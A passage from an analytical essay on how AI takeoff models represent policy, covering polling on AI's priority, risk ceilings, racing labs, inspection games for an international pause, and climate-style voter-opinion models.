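AI became a higher public priority during the same months. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. Support for more regulation rose much less, from 60 percent in December to 66 percent in October.

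Most people who wanted regulation in October had therefore probably wanted it all along, but more of them now considered it important. A model with a single variable for "public support" would not capture this change, which matters because politicians can safely ignore a view held by two-thirds of voters if few of them care much about it. AI was still a much lower priority than inflation, at 61 percent, or jobs and the economy, at 44 percent.

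Legislators also can't infer a specific policy from public agreement that AI is moving too fast. In a poll from September 24 to 28, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a voter who wants slower AI may not know whom to vote for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, which gives analysts more reason to model a limit on its pace than a complete halt.

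The incidents may have caused some of the rise in AI's priority, but congressional campaigns were also under way, and data centers had become an issue in major races and in November's local ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data center because of its water use isn't reacting to AI capability.

The Medicare breach could help researchers separate some of these causes. It happened in June, but Australians learned of it in September, and AI did not become more capable on the day of the announcement. If a polling company was interviewing people that week, researchers could compare answers from just before and just after the announcement. This would measure the effect of the news alone, though they would need later polls to see whether the effect lasted.

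### The case for external shocks

Because the evidence is so thin, an analyst might reasonably prefer to model policy as an external shock. Anyone can see what "research stops for 12 months from January 2028" assumes, and can change the date or the length. If a model instead uses an equation for how policy responds to events, someone who distrusts it would first have to find the parameter that most affects the result.

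It can be very hard to estimate when AI will become the public's top issue. Between August and October, the share of Americans who considered AI a top issue rose by five points a month. If that continued, AI would reach inflation's current 61 percent in June 2027. The average rise since December 2025 was only 1.4 points a month, which would move that date to early 2029. The gap between the two dates is longer than Gan's whole takeoff. A model in which Congress acts when AI becomes the top issue would therefore produce an early intervention or none, depending on which polls the analyst used.

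Analysts also have very few cases that show how governments react. After similar incidents, the EU sent questions, Australia planned a regulator and the United States accepted self-regulation. An average of these three responses would not describe any of them. The effect of a response also depends on which country hosts the labs, since a strict Australian law would do little to slow research in California.

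A false feedback equation can do more harm than an openly artificial shock. In the example of the government that reacts in month 11, changing the response time from three months to six reduces the delay to TED-AI from four months to one. If the analyst guesses six, the model will seem to show that regulation hardly matters. Readers may trust this result more than a "what if" because the model appears to include politics, even though the result comes almost entirely from the guess.

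Modeling policy as an external shock also suits policymakers. A senator deciding how to vote on a compute limit wants to know what the limit would do, and gains little from a model that predicts her vote. Gan takes this approach, saying that he examines what a rule can achieve if labs follow it and leaves aside whether they will.

The defense is weaker when an analyst uses the model to forecast when TED-AI will arrive. A forecast has to include what governments are likely to do, and leaving politics out amounts to assuming that they will do nothing new. The defense is also weaker when firms know that a policy is coming, since their preparations are part of the policy's effect. An analyst can reduce both problems without a full model of politics by having the policy start when AI reaches a given level of capability, trying several response times and showing every result. The analyst still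 has to choose how strict the policy is, but readers can see how much the results depend on the speed of the response.

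## Models in which firms, governments and voters respond

A policy that starts at a chosen level of capability responds to the takeoff only once. Some models let the policy keep responding, and others let companies, governments or voters choose what to do. Each addition replaces an assumption about behavior with assumptions about what people want, which usually have less evidence behind them.

### A ceiling on danger

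Gan turns the AI Futures Project's proposed risk ceiling into an equation. It uses the danger formula from his analysis of pauses, with h(F) for existing models, k(F) for each step to a stronger one and S for safety knowledge. If danger may not exceed c a month, the fastest pace at which the lab may advance is

dF/dt = [c · e^S − h(F)] / k(F).

The ceiling c is fixed, but the permitted pace falls as models become more dangerous and rises as researchers learn to make them safer. Gan sets c at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. At that level the rule has no effect for the first 13 months of the takeoff. The lab then slows just enough to stay at the ceiling, moves its spare research compute to safety, and reaches TED-AI in month 30 instead of month 18.

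This rule only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, though it sounds strict, because the lab in effect takes on nearly all the danger it allows. The lab accumulates about 0.20 of total danger before reaching the ceiling and about 0.83 more during roughly 17 months there. The total of 1.03 gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−1.03), or about 64 percent, close to Gan's figure.

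A lab that prepares has a much lower chance of catastrophe under the same ceiling and delay. In the policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first year. It then follows its original path a year late, which takes only an eighth of its larger chip stock, and uses the rest for more safety research. TED-AI again arrives in month 30, but the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. Customers get nothing for those 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. A version with 7.5 months of initial safety research reduces that loss to 4.1 percent but raises the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent.

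So an analyst who writes "regulation responds to risk" should say whether it responds to the current risk or to the risk the lab is heading for. The results also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both the ceiling and a 12-month limit on delay. Across Gan's ten versions of how safety research works, the ceiling's effect ranges from raising the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points to lowering it by 74.

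### A planner who learns by waiting

Gan's ceiling responds to danger that assessors can already measure. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who doesn't know whether a new technology is dangerous at all. The planner believes with probability μ that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so every year without a disaster is mildly good news:

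dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ).

In their example, the planner's belief in a disaster, μ, starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

The economy has many sectors, and the planner decides when each one should switch to the new technology. If a disaster happens, the technology becomes harmful wherever it is used, and half of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and adds the others as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

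If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm from misuse grows with what the technology can do. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the technology's value when growth is faster. The planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so most of the value of a technology growing at 3.8 percent lies far in the future. Going without it for the first ten years loses only 2 percent of its total discounted output, compared with 13 percent at the lower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman state in the abstract of the published version (2024) that faster growth makes the optimal rate of adoption slower if the damages are large.

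Firms in the model adopt too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. The planner can correct their timing with a tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore. The tax changes as the planner learns, and it eventually fades to zero if and only if λ is larger than the technology's growth rate. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can temporarily ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors and leave firms in the others free to choose.

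This policy is fully endogenous, since the tax follows from beliefs that the model computes. But the model doesn't carry over easily to a takeoff. In the 18 months that Gan allows, the planner's estimate of the probability of a disaster would fall only from 20 to about 19 percent, so the planner would learn almost nothing by waiting. The mathematics also requires the technology's growth rate to be lower than the discount rate, which rules out the 20 percent growth that Davidson uses to mark an economic takeoff. The argument for gradual adoption is probably more useful for the years before a takeoff than for the takeoff itself.

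### Learning by doing, and a speed limit

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about the technology at the same rate however widely people use it, so a total ban would be as informative as full deployment. They say they assume this mostly for simplicity. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by doing. Some side effects show up only when many people use a technology, some only after enough time has passed, and some require both. Scaling up reveals more about these effects but can't be undone, while waiting is safe but delays the benefits.

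In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides how far to scale up at each date, and a regulator sets the rules. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm or stand to gain too much from success. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result.

The answer is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm pays no tax below the limit, which rises faster or slower as evidence arrives. The proof relies on the idea that a firm choosing to stay below the limit has a reason to be cautious, such as bad news the regulator hasn't heard. Since the firm is already less cautious than society, society gains when the firm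 holds back.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters for takeoff modeling because modelers often assume that a government will keep a policy for years without checking whether it would want to.

The result covers one firm and one regulator. A firm in a race may go right up to the limit even when it has bad news, because it fears what a competitor will do. The limit would still hold it back, but the regulator would lose the benefit of the firm's private caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo also give no numbers, so a modeler would have to decide how quickly evidence about AI arrives and how much of it comes from using AI.

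### Labs that choose their own speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a race between three labs. Each lab chooses the share of its compute to give to capability research throughout the takeoff. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

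Each lab asks whether another month of delay would remove enough danger to be worth it. The required reduction in total danger, which Gan calls a hurdle, is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is N times the discount rate because a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together. The second term is the competitive position it loses by doing so. With Gan's values, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule slowed all the labs equally, none would lose position and each would benefit from the others' caution, so the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month.

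| Who chooses the research share | Share of compute for research | Months to TED-AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| One rule for all, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

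Gan assumes the 50 percent share in the first row and chooses κ so that racing labs would pick it. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for labs to race this hard, but not whether they will. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make 50 percent a stable choice. The 69-month takeoff in the last row is not a recommendation, because the rule maximizes the labs' own payoffs and ignores what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe.

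The model is more useful for showing how labs offset part of a policy's effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each lab has less reason to hold back when the industry is safer, so the labs raise their research share to 61 percent and the chance falls only to 66 percent. An analyst who treated the improvement as an external shock would therefore overestimate the reduction in risk by three percentage points.

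Mandatory safety research has a similar effect. In Gan's model, if every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, they all put the other 75 percent into capability research and none into serving customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 54 percent. This response is surely too extreme, because the model's labs get no income from customers during the takeoff and so lose none by abandoning them, whereas a real lab would have to answer to investors. A shift from serving customers to capability research still seems plausible, and for the same reason Gan expects that the White House accord, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

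In the model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the same limit covered all three labs. The labs choose their shares once and can't speed up when a rival pulls ahead, so the model doesn't cover pledges that break down halfway.

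Publishing everything would work better in this model. If every lab released its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would fully share the danger that its research increased. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. But foreign labs, which Gan leaves out of the model, could also read the findings.

### Two governments and an agreement

Gan's paper on agreements turns to the foreign rival. Its leader and follower have the catch-up times described earlier, but now both governments choose whether to pause. The game has four steps:

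1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country then either pauses or secretly continues.
4. If only one continues, inspectors may find out in time. The other country then decides whether to restart its own program or keep waiting.

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the future is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both advance, each gets 1.0. If one advances secretly while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other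 gets 0.6. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the other numbers are illustrative too.

Without inspections, each country does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both race. Inspections change this because a country that gets caught ends up in a race and receives 1.0 instead of 3.2. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and the other country has w months in which to respond, a cheater gets caught in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops paying when

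m · w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383,

where 2.2 is what a cheater loses by getting caught and 1.5 is what each country gains from cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains, so m can't exceed about 0.056. Putting the two limits together, an agreement needs a response time of at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months.

The response time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because their chip stocks keep growing while their AI stays at the same level. A secret program that starts in the second year has to close the same gap as one that starts on the first day, but it has more chips to do it.

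| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspectors. Cooperation stops working after month 18.9.

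The agreement lasts longer if it also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Gan estimates that this cuts the risk under cooperation by about a third, which makes cooperating worth more and cheating less tempting. The agreement then works until month 25.5, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. At month 31.8 cheating still isn't worthwhile, but the game no longer applies because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

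"Works" here means only that inspections make cheating a bad bet for a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have just a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A treaty negotiator would probably want much better odds. Even with enough inspectors, a race remains a stable outcome if each country expects the other to cheat.

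The dates also depend heavily on the assumptions. The agreement ends sooner when the follower relies more on its own chips, because such a follower catches up faster. For a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute, the ratio Parrack uses, Gan's results imply that cooperation ends between month 2.5 and month 8. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement ends in month 10.9.

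Gan also replaces the game's mild risks with those of his own takeoff scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the agreement fails because the leader's threat to restart isn't believable. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather fall behind than join a race that would probably kill everyone. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation isn't worth the cost of the inspectors for more than a few days. The agreement can therefore fail when the risk is either too high or too low.

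It is also unclear whether a breakout is worth 3.2, because the leader in Gan's model still reaches TED-AI first even though the follower overtakes it during a three-year pause. The payoff makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it to attack.

The most obvious way to make a pause last is to freeze compute as well. If both countries did this, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up no matter how long the pause had lasted, and with Gan's payoffs they would keep cooperating indefinitely. This supports Davidson's preference for a deal that limits chip production. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, so the governments in his model can't choose to freeze it.

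### Voters

None of the governments in these models has voters. Climate models had the same gap for a long time. *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* points out that climate projections usually assume a path for emissions and leave out how people respond to the warming that follows. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, built a model in which public opinion produces climate policy, policy changes emissions, and the resulting weather changes opinion.

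The opinion component divides the population into supporters of climate policy, opponents and people in between. People drift toward the views common among those they know, and mostly know people who agree with them. Unusual weather can also change their views, as can a new law, which signals what others consider acceptable. Two biases weaken the effect of weather. People may compare this year's weather only with that of the past eight years, so warmer weather soon feels normal, and opponents may notice cold spells but discount heat.

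The policy component has a single variable, an effective carbon price, which rises or falls each year depending on how many people support and oppose climate policy. A "status quo bias" determines how large a majority must be before the price moves, and how fast it then moves. Another parameter allows past policy to make further change easier or harder. For example, past policy might create a wind industry that lobbies for more, or it might provoke the industries that lose.

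To narrow down the parameters, Moore and colleagues ran the model many times for 2013 to 2020 with different values. They gave more weight to the values that best reproduced opinion polls and carbon prices in nine rich countries. They also used estimates of how Sweden's high carbon price had affected its emissions. The polls suggested that people associate mostly with those who share their opinion, that they change sides slowly and that the weather has little influence on their views. The data narrowed the political parameters much less, though they gave some evidence of status quo bias.

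Moore and colleagues then ran the model 100,000 times to the end of the century. The runs fell into five groups, whose average warming ranged from 1.8°C to 3.6°C. In the largest group, with 48 percent of runs, emissions peak in the 2030s and warming reaches 2.3°C. In just over 5 percent of runs, policy comes decades late because opinion hardly spreads and institutions respond slowly. None of the groups matches the path with no climate policy, which leads to 3.9°C, so a modeler who used that path as the neutral baseline would be choosing an outcome that the model almost never produces.

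### What an AI version would need

A takeoff model could use this structure, replacing emissions with AI capability and the weather with incidents, layoffs and new products. Several parts would have to change.

Besides the three opinion groups, the model would have to track how much people care about AI and how much they know about what it can do. It would also need at least two policy variables, one for limits on research and one for limits on use, because a ban on using AI at work can speed up research by freeing chips, whereas a higher carbon price always pushes emissions down. Voters who are angry about their jobs might affect only the limits on use. Moore and colleagues assume that the rest of the world follows the rich countries' policy after a delay, but in AI, a rival might respond to another country's restraint by speeding up.

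The time step would have to shrink from a year to a month or less, and some of the psychology might work differently at that speed. People may judge the weather against the past eight years. If they judge AI the same way, an 18-month takeoff would be over long before they got used to it, so alarm might fade less than it has over the climate.

The hardest part of building an AI version would be getting data. Moore and colleagues had eight years of polls and prices from nine countries, but learned little from them about how governments turn opinion into policy. For AI, there is perhaps a year of rapidly changing opinion and a handful of government responses to draw on. A model that reflected this uncertainty would probably produce a very wide spread of outcomes. It could still be worth building, because it would show which unknowns cause most of the spread, and pollsters could then measure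 those.

### People playing the governments

In role-play exercises such as the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise and Intelligence Rising, people take the place of the missing equations by playing governments and AI companies. A facilitator describes how far AI has advanced, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator works out the consequences and moves the game forward in time. Unlike the governments in Gan's model, players can bluff, misunderstand each other or propose a treaty nobody had thought of.

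Such a game is weak evidence about real governments. The facilitator usually decides how fast AI improves and whether a policy works, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator's own beliefs about takeoff. Players have minutes to make decisions that would take a cabinet months, they don't have to win an election afterwards, and people who spend a day playing a game about AI are unlikely to be typical officials. Each session also produces only one history, and the players change from session to session.

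Organizers could learn more by running the same game many times and changing one thing, such as whether the takeoff lasts 18 months or 36, or whether the first serious accident becomes public. If groups with the slower takeoff agreed to a pause much more often, modelers would have a reason to make the chance of a pause depend on takeoff speed, which they can't do with a shock at a fixed date. The games still wouldn't show how likely a real pause is.
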